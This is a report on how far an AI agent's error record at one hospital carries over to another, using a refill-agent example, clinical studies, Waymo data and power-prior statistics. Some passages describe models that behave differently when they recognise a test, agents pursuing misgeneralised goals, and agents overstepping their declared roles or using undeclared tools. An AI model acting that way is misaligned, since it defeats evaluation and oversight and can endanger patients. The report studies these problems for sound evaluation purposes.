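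To test whether the networks were using the difference between hospitals, Zech and colleagues built training sets that differed only in how common pneumonia was at each hospital. When it was equally common at both, the networks performed similarly on images from Indiana. When it was ten times as common at one as at the other, the networks scored higher on images from the training hospitals but not on Indiana's. Hospital B should therefore ask for separate results from each earlier site, because a pooled figure can be higher than the result at any of them.

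*A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* cites a systematic review in which most imaging models did worse on external data, and almost a quarter of studies reported a performance drop of more than 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1. A tool can also perform well on average but poorly at one site. *A multimodal large language model for evidence-based autism spectrum disorder screening* (2026) reports a mean AUC of 0.961 across six test groups drawn from 27 sites, but in one group about three in ten of the children the tool flagged did not have autism.

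### Language models at several hospitals

The evidence is mixed on whether language models handle unfamiliar notes better than older tools do, and the difficulty of the task seems to matter a lot. Language models might be expected to do better because they are trained on far more varied text.

*Automated Identification of Complex Percutaneous Coronary Intervention from Cardiac Catheterization Reports* (Bhatt, Warner and colleagues, 2026) tested one model, Llama 3.3 70B, with the same instructions at three hospitals in Yale's system. The model's accuracy in identifying reports that described a procedure to open a blocked heart artery ranged from 95.5% to 100% across the hospitals. Its accuracy ranged from 75.6% to 88.2% when it judged whether the procedure was complex, which required counting the blockages and stents in a long narrative. Complex procedures were equally common at all three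 hospitals, at about 22%, but the notes differed in style and length, so differences in recording are the most likely cause of the variation in accuracy.

In some studies, accuracy depended more on the hospital than on the model. *Benchmarking Open-Source Large Language Models for Breast Ultrasound Report Processing* tested how well models found basic errors in reports from three hospitals. Freely available models averaged 47%, 33% and 42% accuracy, and commercial ones averaged 49%, 33% and 46%. Commercial models scored at most four points higher than free ones at any hospital, while the gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring hospitals was about 15 points.

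An AI tool can perform much worse at a hospital other than the one that first used it. *Evaluating real-world deployment of an HL7-CDA-aligned LLM for ICD-10-CM coding* reports that one version of a model that assigns diagnosis codes had an F1 score of 0.76 in live use at one hospital and 0.63 on past records from another. Doctors at the second hospital wrote differently and left different sections incomplete.

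Older text tools also perform differently across sites. *GS-BrainText* (Alex, Grover and colleagues, 2026) tested a program that uses hand-written rules to extract diagnoses from brain scan reports. Its F1 score ranged from 0.86 to 0.98 across five Scottish health boards. Experts created the reference answers by correcting the program's own output, so they may have missed some of its omissions, and the true scores may be lower.

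A tool can also be accurate at a new site but not worth using there. In *A real-world feasibility evaluation of LLM-based clinical prediction*, Liu, Brown and colleagues (2026) used language models to predict which emergency patients would return within nine days and need admission. At Weill Cornell in New York, the best language model had an AUC of 0.746, against 0.723 for the best conventional model. At Vanderbilt in Tennessee, the language model's AUC was higher, at 0.789, but a simple statistical formula reached 0.799 at far lower cost. The researchers suggest that Vanderbilt's coded data already contained most of the useful information. The comparison between sites is loose, because they used different commercial models and Vanderbilt's sample had only 106 patients who returned and needed admission.

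Some tools do transfer well. *Large Language Models for Psychiatric Diagnosis Based on Multicenter Real-World Clinical Records* reports that three language models gave stable diagnoses at six centres with different patients and writing habits. It suggests that the models relied on core symptoms instead of local phrasing, and that such tools may not need local retraining. This may well be true of the diagnoses tested. But the Yale results show that a model can transfer well between two hospitals on an easy task and badly between the same hospitals on a harder one, so success on one task is weak evidence of success on another.

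### Whether every site should validate, and how often

Local validation means measuring a system's performance on the new site's cases before relying on it. The argument for requiring it everywhere starts from how much a tool's results can differ between hospitals. An outside test at one hospital shows how a tool did with that hospital's patients, records and definitions, and the next hospital may differ in all three. The Epic tool's results varied so widely that a buyer who had seen only one of them could have badly misjudged how it would perform elsewhere.

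A single outside test can also make a tool look worse than it would be at other hospitals. *Rethinking external validation for the target population* (2026) ranked patients at outside hospitals by how closely they resembled the patients used to build a model. Prediction errors rose as the resemblance fell. A poor result may therefore reflect one hospital's unusual patients, and a hospital with more typical patients could reject a tool that would have worked well there.

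The argument for repeating the test is that hospitals change. *From bedside to bench* argues that no tool is ever "fully validated", because populations and care practices evolve. *Ethical Pitfalls in AI‐Based Predictive Models in Surgery* describes validation as a snapshot. *Development and Validation of Echocardiography Artificial Intelligence Models* reports growing calls for tests at each site before use and at intervals afterwards. It is less clear how quickly performance declines. Dutta and colleagues looked for week-by-week deterioration over five and a half months and found none.

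Measurements of a tool's accuracy can also be misleading if they are taken after doctors start seeing its alerts. The alerts may prompt doctors to order more blood cultures and antibiotics, and under some definitions those orders help determine whether a patient counts as having sepsis. The tool then appears more accurate because doctors acted on its alerts. Wong, Currey and colleagues acknowledge this risk, though sepsis rates at their sites stayed about the same. A hospital can avoid it by running a silent trial, in which the tool processes live cases but its output doesn't affect anyone, as the Massachusetts hospitals did.

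The main objection to local testing is that someone has to establish the right answer for each case, and small hospitals often lack the staff. *Bridging the Artificial Intelligence Translation Gap in Perioperative Pulmonary and Respiratory Complications* argues against a universal minimum and for basing the amount of testing on how widely a hospital will use the tool and the consequences of its mistakes. That seems right, because a tool that sorts old reports for research needs less testing than one that decides who gets antibiotics.

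Automation can reduce the work of checking a tool at each site. *A Multi-agent Large Language Model Framework to Automatically Assess Performance* (2025) describes how Rohren and colleagues checked a commercial tool that detects bleeding in the brain by using a language model to read radiologists' reports on 332,809 head scans from 37 practices. The paper's framework combines several models to correct one another's mistakes, because individual models varied substantially. But a language model that reads local reports can also be affected by domain shift, so a hospital should have a person check a sample of its answers.

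Automation does not solve the problem of small samples. The two critical access hospitals in Massachusetts had only 102 sepsis cases between them during the study. Suppose Hospital B runs the warning tool from the worked example silently on 1,000 patients, of whom 20 have the condition, and the tool catches 16. The true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 92%. The estimated false alarm rate, based on the other 980 patients, would be accurate to within about two percentage points. A small hospital can therefore find out fairly soon whether false alarms will overwhelm its nurses, but it may need years of its own cases, or cases from similar hospitals, to know how many patients the tool misses.

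## What changes when an AI agent moves to a new site

The tools in the last section only made predictions, so a new hospital affected them mainly through the records they read. The refill agent also looks up charts, follows refill rules, questions patients, sends prescriptions and refers difficult requests to pharmacists, and each of these steps can work differently at Hospital B. Its error rate could therefore change even if both hospitals had the same patients and kept identical charts.

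In *MedicalHarness*, Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026) measured how much an agent's results depend on its scaffold, the software around the model. They ran five models in five scaffolds on 107 medical tasks, three times each. The scaffold, including how well it suited the particular model, accounted for about a quarter of the variation in scores, and no scaffold was best for every model and task. Google's Gemma 4, for example, answered 77% of questions about long patient histories correctly in one scaffold and 49% in another. All five models were fairly small, so the scaffold's share may differ for the strongest models.

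### How much an agent varies when nothing changes

Hospital B can't attribute a change in the agent's results to the move unless it knows how much those results vary without a move. In Princeton's study of 15 models, Rabanser and colleagues measure this variation as consistency. If an agent succeeds in a fraction p of its attempts at a task, its consistency on that task is (2p − 1)². The score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time.

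Two agents can each get 80% of a set of difficult refill requests right but differ in consistency. One always succeeds on the same four-fifths and fails on the rest, so its consistency is 1. The other gets each request right in four attempts out of five, for a consistency of 0.36. Hospital B can identify the requests the first agent fails in a single run and send them to a pharmacist. The second agent might fail a request next time even if it got that request right in Hospital A's log. Consistency was low in all 15 models, even though the researchers set the models' adjustable randomness to zero where they could. In an extreme case from *SaaS-Bench* (2026), one model scored 0.80 on an expense claim in one run and 0.10 in another.

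Agents in the Princeton study also reported how confident they were after each task, so that researchers could see whether their failures were predictable. Recent models' stated confidence is closer to their success rate than older models' was. But if an agent reports 95% confidence in every decision and gets 95% of them right, its confidence doesn't show which 5% are wrong. On open-ended tasks, recent models were not noticeably better than older ones at reporting lower confidence when they failed, and some were worse. Hospital B therefore can't count on the refill agent to refer the requests it would get wrong.

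The safety results were better. The newest models broke far fewer rules on 26 customer service tasks, and most violations were of low or moderate severity. Wrong charges and refunds were still the most common violation. The closest equivalent for the refill agent is probably a wrong dose or quantity.

### Tools and error messages

At Hospital A, the agent's laboratory tool returns an error when the laboratory system is down, and the agent refers the refill request to a pharmacist. Hospital B's tool instead returns an empty list, the same result as for a patient with no abnormal results. The agent then approves the refill, and the log shows a normal lookup and approval.

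Recent models cope fairly well with faults they can detect. When Rabanser and colleagues gave each tool call a one-in-five chance of failing, most models did nearly as well as before. The same was true when the researchers renamed fields and changed data formats.

Reorganising the tools can do far more damage. Hospital A might have separate tools for approving, refusing and referring a request, while Hospital B has a single tool with a field for the decision. *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents* (Liu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested such changes on 2,748 tasks, without altering the tasks or the available actions. Merging all the tools for one type of work into a single tool cut success by a median of 19 percentage points across nine open models, while splitting tools up did little harm. Success ranged from complete failure to 97% depending on the arrangement. Two closed models were less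 affected, but their results still varied by 32 points, and they did worst with long catalogues of tools.

The changes Princeton tested were milder, which probably explains why its results look more reassuring. Liu and colleagues also found that training fixed a weakness only when it included that kind of arrangement, and that the reliable way to predict success with a new arrangement was to run a small sample of the real tasks. So ten thousand requests handled with Hospital A's tools may reveal less about how an agent will perform at Hospital B than a much smaller number handled with Hospital B's tools.

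Hospital B's system may also offer tools that Hospital A's lacked, such as separate tools for renewing a regular prescription and reissuing one from a hospital stay. Chattopadhyay, Halder and Roy (2026), in *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift*, changed the tools available to a small model and found that extra, similar tools caused most of the drop in its performance, while renamed fields and outdated descriptions mattered less. A program that compared each call with the tool's specification could detect 65 of the 67 failures caused by the changes, and a repair step fixed 52 of them. But the model also failed some tasks for other reasons, and about a fifth of all its wrong calls were valid in form. A call that renews the wrong medicine would pass the same check, so someone who knows the right answer has to review it.

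Training can also make a model keep using old tools. In *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* (2026), a model trained on fixed examples still tended to call a tool after the researchers had replaced it.

### Written and unwritten rules

Suppose Hospital A lets the agent renew blood pressure medicine for anyone who has seen a doctor in the past year, while Hospital B requires a visit in the past six months. If someone copies Hospital A's instructions to Hospital B without changing this rule, the agent will approve requests that Hospital B forbids, even though it follows the instructions as accurately as it did at Hospital A.

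*Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) gives an example from a test about abuse of a referral scheme. The evidence on one account earned four points for "no violation" and three for misleading advertising, and both findings were eligible. Under the earlier rule, the finding with the most points won, so the right decision was to do nothing. An amended rule gave priority to any eligible finding that called for closing the account, so the right decision on the same facts was to close it.

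Hospital A's figure of 20 errors in 10,000 also depends on Hospital A's rules. Hospital B could apply its own rules to the logged requests and count how many of the approved ones it would have refused. The count might be several hundred. This check would take little work if the rules are simple enough for a program to apply.

Unwritten rules are harder to find. Perhaps Hospital B's pharmacists never renew lithium without phoning the psychiatric clinic, because the clinic keeps its blood results in a separate system. Everyone in the pharmacy knows this but no document mentions it, so the agent sees no abnormal result and approves the refill. *$\tau^\tau$-Bench* (2026) tests this problem. A developer must write the rules for a customer service agent from a company's records, but some of the documents contradict each other and only a simulated manager knows a few of the rules, so the developer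 has to work out what to ask. Asking Hospital B's pharmacists to describe the last few refills they refused may reveal more than asking them to list their rules.

An agent that has been told about the lithium rule may still fail to apply it properly. *PolicyBank* (2026) tests this with three variants of each task affected by a gap in the rules: a simpler version, one with a different customer, and one with added complications. For lithium, the complicated version might involve a patient who asks for four medicines at once and mentions lithium last.

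### Permissions, users and memory

An agent's record covers only what its permissions allowed. Suppose a pharmacy runs out of 20 mg tablets and the agent tries to change the prescription to 40 mg tablets without halving the number the patient takes. Hospital A's system doesn't let the agent change a tablet's strength, so the attempt fails and a pharmacist handles the prescription. Hospital A records no error. At Hospital B, where the agent can change the strength, the patient gets a double dose. A vendor should therefore supply the log of blocked actions along with the log of completed ones.

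Patients can also affect the agent's decisions, depending on how much room the rules give them. *PersonaChatBench* (2026) varies how simulated customers talk, what they ask for and how they react to a refusal. In a pilot with one model, the customers' behaviour changed the outcome only when the policy allowed a different one. The final test uses 132 such cases and eight types of customer who had changed outcomes, so its scores describe users who can influence an agent, not customers in general. Persistence won't get a patient an early refill if Hospital A never allows them. But if Hospital B allows them for travel, patients there may soon learn to mention a holiday, and the agent's error rate will depend on how well it checks such claims.

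Some agents also keep a memory of earlier work, which the vendor may bring to the new site. *MemEvoBench* (2026) includes a scenario in which an agent remembers giving full refunds for lost parcels and does the same for a customer who signed for the goods, contrary to the returns policy. The refill agent might remember that a particular clinic at Hospital A always accepted early inhaler refills and treat this as normal at Hospital B. Memories of how to use tools can also go out of date. The survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) says that systems rarely track which version of a tool a stored habit applies to.

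An agent's remembered habit may conflict with a written procedure. *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026) studies cases in which nobody has specified which should prevail. These cases have no right answer, so researchers can only measure whether an agent tends to follow the habit or the procedure. Hospital B can avoid this ambiguity by stating that its own rules always take priority.

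The new hospital could also erase the agent's memory, which would protect the privacy of Hospital A's patients as well. But the agent would then differ from the one that earned the track record, and it might perform worse. *AgentEHR* (2026) tests whether experience carries over by letting agents learn from 100 examples per task in one set of hospital records and then use those examples on other sets. But all the records come from one Boston hospital, so the test provides little evidence about a move between hospitals.

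### Other agents and human reviewers

At Hospital A, a receptionist sorts incoming messages and sends only refill requests to the AI refill agent. Hospital B uses another AI agent to sort messages. That agent reads that the refill agent "handles medication requests" and forwards it a message from a patient who wants a higher dose. The refill agent then treats the request as a renewal.

Red Hat's *Auditing behavioral compliance* (2026) explains that agents often delegate work to each other based on such descriptions, and that nothing in the process checks whether the descriptions are accurate. Red Hat built a tool that compares an agent's behaviour with its declared job, and found that agents were most likely to overstep on requests close to that job. In one example, a weather agent that was asked about hiking trails near Denver looked up the weather and then recommended trails. Red Hat also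 describes agents that politely refuse a request after using undeclared tools. Hospital B would miss this if it read only the agent's replies.

If the agent makes one serious error in 500 requests, a pharmacist who checks 50 a day will see one about every two weeks, and may well start approving requests without reading them. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, warns of the same problem with partly automated cars in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), because supervising is monotonous and many drivers trust the technology too much. Referrals can also fail. At Hospital B, they might go to an inbox that nobody opens at weekends, so a correct referral on Friday evening would leave a patient without medicine until Monday.

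A hospital might want to replace some of this human checking with software that predicts when an agent is about to fail. *Divergent Paths* (2026) found that such a predictor worked across different agents but not on types of work missing from its training, and advises against using one in an unfamiliar domain. Hospital A's monitoring software would therefore need its own test at Hospital B.

### Lost skill and wrong goals

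An agent can fail at a new site because it can no longer do the job, or because it competently does the wrong job. In goal misgeneralisation, one form of the second problem, a system keeps its abilities in new conditions but pursues a goal that only happened to match the intended one before.

Perhaps the refill agent learned during training to approve any request that matches an earlier prescription. At Hospital A this was almost always right, because nurses had already phoned patients whose health had changed and removed their requests. Hospital B has no nurses doing this, so the agent now approves some dangerous requests by following the same rule, even though it works quickly and none of its tool calls fail.

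Lost skill and a wrong goal produce different errors. Lost skill usually shows up as failed calls, unfinished requests and errors in both directions. An agent with the wrong goal makes tidy errors, mostly in one direction, and may score very well on consistency. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that their measures have this limit, since an agent can be consistent, robust and well calibrated while pursuing goals its users don't share.

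Hospital B can often find the cause of a failure by rerunning the failed requests with some help. If the agent gets them right when given the missing laboratory result, the problem was finding information. If it gets them right when the instructions state Hospital B's rule, it was following the wrong rule. If it has the facts and the rule and still approves the requests, the model is probably at fault, and the hospital needs to restrict the agent until the vendor can explain why. Better tools or wider permissions would only let an agent with the wrong goal do more damage.

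### Driverless cars in several cities

Driverless cars are the best-documented case of one AI system working at many sites. Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities, and its crash figures can be compared with those of local human drivers.

The miles, rates and injury reductions in the table come from Waymo's own data through June 2026. The last column comes from the IIHS study, which covers 2021 to 2024 and counts every crash that a person would normally report to the police.

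| City | Driverless miles (millions) | Injury crashes per million miles, Waymo | Injury crashes per million miles, humans | Difference in injury crashes | Difference in police-reportable crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | −71% | −76% |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% | −35% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | −65% | −71% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | −84% | +4% |
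| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | −87% | not studied |

Waymo's injury rate is well below the human rate in all five cities, which is good evidence that most of the system's skill carries over from one city to another. Waymo's rate also varies less between cities, with the highest about 1.7 times the lowest, compared with 3.4 times for human drivers. A large gap between the two rates in one city may therefore reflect dangerous human driving there more than unusually good performance by Waymo's cars.

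San Francisco is Waymo's best city by Waymo's own measure and its second worst in the IIHS study. The two measures count different crashes over different years, and Waymo adjusts the human crash rate for the parts of the city where its cars drive most. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that the IIHS result may be due to inconsistent decisions about which crashes count as police-reportable. As with the Epic sepsis tool, the definition of failure can change how sites appear to rank.

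Safety in a new city also takes a long time to judge. Atlanta's rate implies about seven injury crashes in more than eight million miles, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3 to 1.7 per million miles. Waymo left Atlanta out of its earlier comparison, which ran through December 2025, because it had too little mileage there. Austin's rate fell from 0.65 in that comparison to 0.52 by June, but chance could easily explain the drop, which reflects roughly seven crashes in the first 10.7 million miles and four in the next 10.3 million. The IIHS result for Austin also rests on a small sample.

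Waymo still runs local checks in each new city, despite its record elsewhere. Waymo (2025) says that it compares the system's driving there with a proven baseline, looks for unusual local conditions, adjusts the system if necessary and validates it. The company also says that each city brings fewer surprises. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Discusses How It Knows When Robotaxis Are Safe To Deploy* (2025) reports that Waymo applies the same kind of review, with twelve acceptance criteria, to new areas, new vehicles and safety-relevant software updates.

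Waymo also opens gradually in new cities. In Dallas, it carried nearly 150,000 riders from a list of people who had expressed interest before it let everyone book (Waymo, 2026). Denver averages about 56 inches of snow a year, while Nashville, the coldest earlier Waymo city, gets under five. The Next Web's *Waymo opens driverless rides in Denver, San Diego and Tampa* notes that the company hasn't said whether its cars will drive in snow, though it designs them to stop safely when conditions get too bad. Hospital B could similarly start the agent on familiar medicines and have it refer everything else.

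Public authorities don't automatically accept a safety record from elsewhere either. Local rules blocked Waymo's plan for New York. Axios' *The potential roadblocks to Waymo's national rollout* (2025) reports that the company was seeking legal clarity in Washington state, Minnesota and Illinois, and that several Minneapolis city council members were interested in requiring a human driver in every car. Some of this resistance comes from labour unions and concerns about taxi drivers' jobs, which a good safety record can't resolve.

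Federal data are of limited help to a city that wants to check for itself. Companies must report crashes but not the miles they drive, so the IIHS researchers could calculate crash rates only for Waymo, which publishes its mileage voluntarily. They concluded that the current system can't support continuous monitoring of a large expansion. Hospitals would have the same problem if an agent vendor reported 20 errors but not the number of requests. Wrong refills are also often harder to notice than crashes, which are usually obvious.

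### The gap between tests and real use

Much of the evidence about agents comes from tests in which someone has already gathered the relevant material. Hua and Lian (2026), in *WorkWorlds*, measured how much this helps. They rebuilt a pharmaceutical company from a real firm's records. Two industry experts wrote eight tasks based on real events, and each expert picked out the files needed for each task. Three agents then did each task four times with every file an employee in that job could see (775 in some jobs) and twice with each expert's selection (a median of nine files).

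The agents met 76.7% of the requirements with the selected files and 68.0% with all of them. The size of the gap is uncertain, with a margin of error running from 1 to nearly 16 percentage points, because there were only eight tasks. Its cause is clearer. Agents found the necessary evidence 90.4% of the time with the selected files and 72.8% with all of them, but once they had found it, they did about equally well in both conditions. They scored lower with all the files because they were missing facts, as the refill agent would be if the crucial kidney result were in a scanned letter among hundreds of documents.

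Test results also depend on who builds the test. When Hua and Lian switched from one expert's files to the other's for the same task, the pass rate changed by 6.6 points on average. A vendor that prepares its own demonstration charts could gain that much without intending to mislead. Tests can also contain mistakes. Rabanser and colleagues dropped 24 of the 50 airline tasks in a widely used customer service benchmark because earlier research had found errors in them, such as wrong answer keys.

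A model may also recognise a test and behave differently in it. Developers have reported models remarking during an evaluation that it looked like a test. Such a remark doesn't prove that the model would act differently in ordinary work, but it makes good results harder to interpret, because the model may have behaved well only because it was being tested.

For Hospital B, this means that good behaviour on invented patients is weaker evidence than good behaviour on live requests. An invented chart may have a suspiciously tidy history, or a patient who answers every question immediately. The hospital can test for this effect by giving the agent the same clinical problem in an obviously artificial chart and in a realistic one. If the agent is more careful with the artificial one, its test results are too optimistic. Clinicians probably also take more care when watched, so FPPE has a milder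 version of this problem.

### Where the comparison with clinicians holds and where it fails

The refill agent's record, like a surgeon's, depends on local tools, colleagues and habits. A surgeon who joins a new hospital adjusts by asking the nurses where things are and noticing that the psychiatric clinic keeps its own results. An agent without a memory can't adjust this way, so it will make the same mistake on its thousandth day as on its first unless somebody changes its instructions.

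Because an AI agent can be copied, hospitals can test it in a way they can't test a surgeon. To separate a surgeon's skill from her hospital's, researchers had to find surgeons who worked at two hospitals and then allow for differences between the patients. Hospitals A and B can instead give identical copies of the agent the same 500 charts, with each hospital using its own tools and rules. Any difference in the results beyond the agent's normal variation must then come from the two set-ups. If the hospitals swap one part at a time, such as the refill rules, they can find out which part causes the difference.

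Replaying old requests works less well when the agent has to hold a conversation. If the agent at Hospital B asks a patient in a past case whether she has felt dizzy, and nobody asked her that at the time, the chart contains no answer. Someone has to invent one or stop the replay. Old requests are therefore best for testing decisions that depend only on the chart.

Hospital B can also run thousands of tests, which it needs to detect rare errors. If the agent makes one serious error per 500 requests on average, the hospital would need about 1,500 requests for a 95% chance of seeing even one. An agent could get through them overnight, whereas a surgeon might need several years to do that many operations. The limit is how much time pharmacists have to judge the results.

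Updates weaken the comparison most, because an agent's record may belong to a model that the vendor has since replaced. Rabanser and colleagues warn that an update can change reliability in ways that accuracy alone doesn't reveal, and that even small changes to instructions can affect how an agent behaves. An updated agent that still gets 97% of requests right might now fail on different ones, including some that pharmacists stopped checking because the old version handled them well.

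Shared faults matter more to the health system than to any one hospital. Suppose 100 hospitals each hire a different clinician, and each clinician has an independent 1% chance of being dangerous. On average, one hospital will have a dangerous clinician, and more than a handful is extremely unlikely. If all 100 instead use the same agent, and it has a 1% chance of a dangerous hidden fault, the average is still one hospital, but there is a 99% chance that no hospital has the fault and a 1% chance that all of them do. Buying a second agent to check the first gives less protection than it seems because, as Rabanser and colleagues point out, models often share training data and tend to fail together. However, once one hospital finds the fault, the vendor can correct every copy, which is impossible with 100 separate clinicians.

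## How much a record from one site counts at another

Hospital B has evidence about the refill agent from Hospital A's record, which shows 20 serious errors in 10,000 requests, and from its own trial. Combining the two takes only simple arithmetic once someone has decided how much each of Hospital A's requests should count at Hospital B.

### A local trial without errors

Suppose Hospital B's pharmacists check the agent's first 300 decisions and find no serious errors. If the true error rate is q, the chance of n correct decisions in a row is (1 − q)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of q that makes this chance 5%:

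(1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives q ≈ 3/n

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20. After 300 error-free tasks, the bound is 1%. The earlier limit of 1 in 4,300 for OPPE comes from the same shortcut, called the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) gave the rule for samples above 30 and urged surgeons to remember it whenever they read of a complication rate of zero.

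So 300 clean decisions do not rule out an error rate almost five times the one Hospital A observed. To show that the rate is below 0.2%, Hospital B would need about 1,500 error-free tasks. At three minutes a review, that is 75 hours of a pharmacist's time. A small hospital with 50 requests a week would need 30 weeks to receive that many.

Many good agents would fail this test. An agent with a true serious-error rate of 0.1%, half of Hospital A's figure, has only a 22% chance of completing 1,500 requests without a serious error. Hospital B can instead plan a longer trial that allows a few. About 2,400 requests with at most one error, or 3,900 with at most three, would support the same claim. The agent with the 0.1% rate would pass the 3,900-request trial a little under half the time. The hospital has to fix the length beforehand, because if it extends the trial after every error until the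 figures look acceptable, it will pass too many bad agents.

### Adding Hospital A's record at a discount

A power prior adds old data to new data at reduced weight. Ibrahim and Chen proposed it in 2000, and *From priors to performance* (2026) describes the basic version, which raises the likelihood of the old data to a fixed power between 0 and 1. For simple counts, this means multiplying Hospital A's errors and its correct decisions by that power, called the discount factor. At a factor of 0.05, 20 errors in 10,000 tasks become one error in 500. A factor of 0 ignores the record, and a factor of 1 counts Hospital A's tasks as if they were Hospital B's own.

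The result is a Beta distribution, a standard curve for an uncertain proportion. Hospital B starts from a uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), in which every error rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely. It adds errors to the first number and correct decisions to the second. With discount factor d and x errors in n local tasks, it gets:

Beta(1 + 20d + x, 1 + 9,980d + n − x)

The table gives the result after 300 error-free local tasks.

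| Discount factor | Hospital A's tasks, as counted | Distribution | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Beta(1, 301) | 0.99% |
| 0.01 | 100 | Beta(1.2, 400.8) | 0.84% |
| 0.05 | 500 | Beta(2, 800) | 0.59% |
| 0.1 | 1,000 | Beta(3, 1,299) | 0.48% |
| 0.5 | 5,000 | Beta(11, 5,291) | 0.32% |
| 1 | 10,000 | Beta(21, 10,281) | 0.28% |

The choice of factor affects the bound more here than the trial does. At a factor of 1, the bound is 0.29% before Hospital B checks any decisions, and 300 error-free decisions lower it only to 0.28%.

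Bad results have just as little effect. Suppose the pharmacists find three serious errors in the 300, which would happen only about 2% of the time if the true rate were 0.2%. At a factor of 1 the bound rises to 0.32%, so the hospital would hardly notice. At 0.05 it rises to 1.1%, and at 0 to 2.6%. Similarly, *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026), draft guidance from the US drug regulator, the FDA, warns that when companies use adult trials to support a medicine for children, the adult data would often overwhelm the children's results, whatever those were, unless the adult data were discounted.

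The choice of prior also affects the bound, at least when the borrowed record counts for little. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* points out that priors meant to express ignorance can lead to conflicting conclusions. If Hospital B replaced the uniform prior with Beta(0.5, 0.5), another common choice, its bound after 300 clean tasks and no borrowing would be 0.64% instead of 0.99%. The hospital should therefore state both its prior and its factor.

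The same formula gives the length of trial that Hospital B needs. These are the error-free local tasks required for each claim:

| Claim about the error rate | Factor 0 | Factor 0.05 | Factor 0.1 | Factor 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1% | 300 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Below 0.5% | 600 | 450 | 260 | 0 |
| Below 0.2% | 1,500 | 1,870 | 2,150 | 4,500 |

In the last row, the trial gets longer as the record counts for more, because Hospital A's record is evidence for an error rate of about 0.2% and can't help show that the rate is lower. A record shortens the trial only if the new site will accept an error rate well above the old site's.

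The zeros are also suspect. Even at a factor of 0.05, Hospital B could claim a rate below 1% without any local testing. Hospitals don't allow this for surgeons, however good their record, and the formula is no reason to allow it for agents. Its result depends on the factor being right, and a local trial is the main way to find out if it isn't.

### Choosing the factor

The discount factor depends on how different the two hospitals are, so it is a judgement that Hospital A's log can't supply. The FDA treats it as a judgement too, and asks companies to justify how much they borrow from earlier data, settle the method before the new trial, and repeat the analysis with other reasonable choices. It also accepts borrowing in practice. The main analysis behind Rebyota, a treatment for recurrent gut infection approved in 2022, formally included data from an earlier trial.

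Reznik (2026), in *The Optimal Discounting Parameter of the Power Prior under Predictive Log-Loss*, worked out which factor would give the best predictions if the difference between the sites were known. For a single error rate, the formula is:

best factor = 1 / (2ND + 1)

N is the number of old tasks. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart the two sites' error rates are. If the rates are p at Hospital A and r at Hospital B, then D = p ln(p/r) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − r)).

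Suppose the agent's true rate is 0.2% at Hospital A and 0.4% at Hospital B. D is then about 0.00062 and the best factor is 0.075, so Hospital A's 10,000 tasks count as about 750 tasks at Hospital B. If Hospital B's rate is 0.3% instead, they count as about 2,100, and if it is 1%, only about 100.

The formula also caps a record's worth at 1/(2D), however long the record is. When the rate doubles between sites, the cap is about 810 tasks. A million requests at Hospital A would therefore be worth only about 60 tasks more than 10,000 requests would, so a vendor adds very little by offering a longer log from the same hospital.

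Hospital B doesn't know its own error rate in advance, so it can't look up D, but a rough guess is enough. Reznik shows that predictions get only slightly worse if the factor is twice the ideal, while counting a large, incompatible record in full is far worse than ignoring it. Discounting the whole record is also better than keeping a sample of it at full weight. These figures are approximate because the formula works best with large samples, and 750 tasks at Hospital A's rate contain only one or two errors.

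Research on driverless cars, using a different method, suggests a similar discount. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) criticises the practice of either reusing a safety record in full or discarding it. In its worked example, a car that has driven safely in winter moves to summer conditions, and the assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous. Even so, a thousand failure-free winter runs replace only about 120 summer runs, or roughly 0.12 each. This figure is not a measurement, because the inputs are illustrative and the method assumes the worst case at each step. But the example shows that a little doubt about the new conditions can greatly reduce how much a record counts.

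Hospital B could also use its own results to set the discount, which the FDA calls dynamic discounting. One way to do this is with a mixture prior. The hospital might start by giving even odds to two possibilities, that Hospital A's record applies in full or that it is irrelevant and the uniform prior should stand. After three errors in 300 local tasks, the first possibility would still have a probability of 88%. After four errors it would have 55%, and after five, 15%. This protects against a badly wrong record, but slowly, since five errors in 300 is already more than eight times Hospital A's rate. It is slow partly because the uniform prior spreads its probability over absurd error rates such as 60%, leaving little for realistic ones.

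### Why ten sites are worth more than ten times the tasks

So far the record has come from one hospital. If the vendor has records from several, Hospital B can see how much the error rate varies between sites, which is what it most needs to know.

Error rates tend to differ by multiples, so they are easier to compare as logarithms. Nobody has published how much the error rates of refill agents vary between sites, so we assume that the natural log of the rate has a standard deviation of 0.8. About two-thirds of sites then have a rate within a factor of 2.2 of the typical one, and the rates at two hospitals picked at random differ by more than a factor of two about half the time.

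Three things make Hospital B's rate uncertain when all the evidence comes from Hospital A: Hospital A may be unusual, Hospital B may be unusual, and 20 errors is a small number. The variances add up:

one site: 0.8² + 0.8² + 1/20 = 1.33

If the same 20 errors came from ten hospitals with 1,000 tasks each, the oddities of the old sites would largely average out:

ten sites: 0.8²/10 + 0.8² + 1/20 = 0.75

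The limits of the 95% interval are the central estimate of 0.2% divided and multiplied by e raised to 1.96 times the square root of the variance.

| Record | Errors | 95% interval for a new site |
|---|---|---|
| One site, 10,000 tasks | 20 | 0.02% to 1.9% |
| One site, 100,000 tasks | 200 | 0.02% to 1.8% |
| Ten sites, 1,000 tasks each | 20 | 0.04% to 1.1% |
| Unlimited sites and tasks | unlimited | 0.04% to 0.96% |

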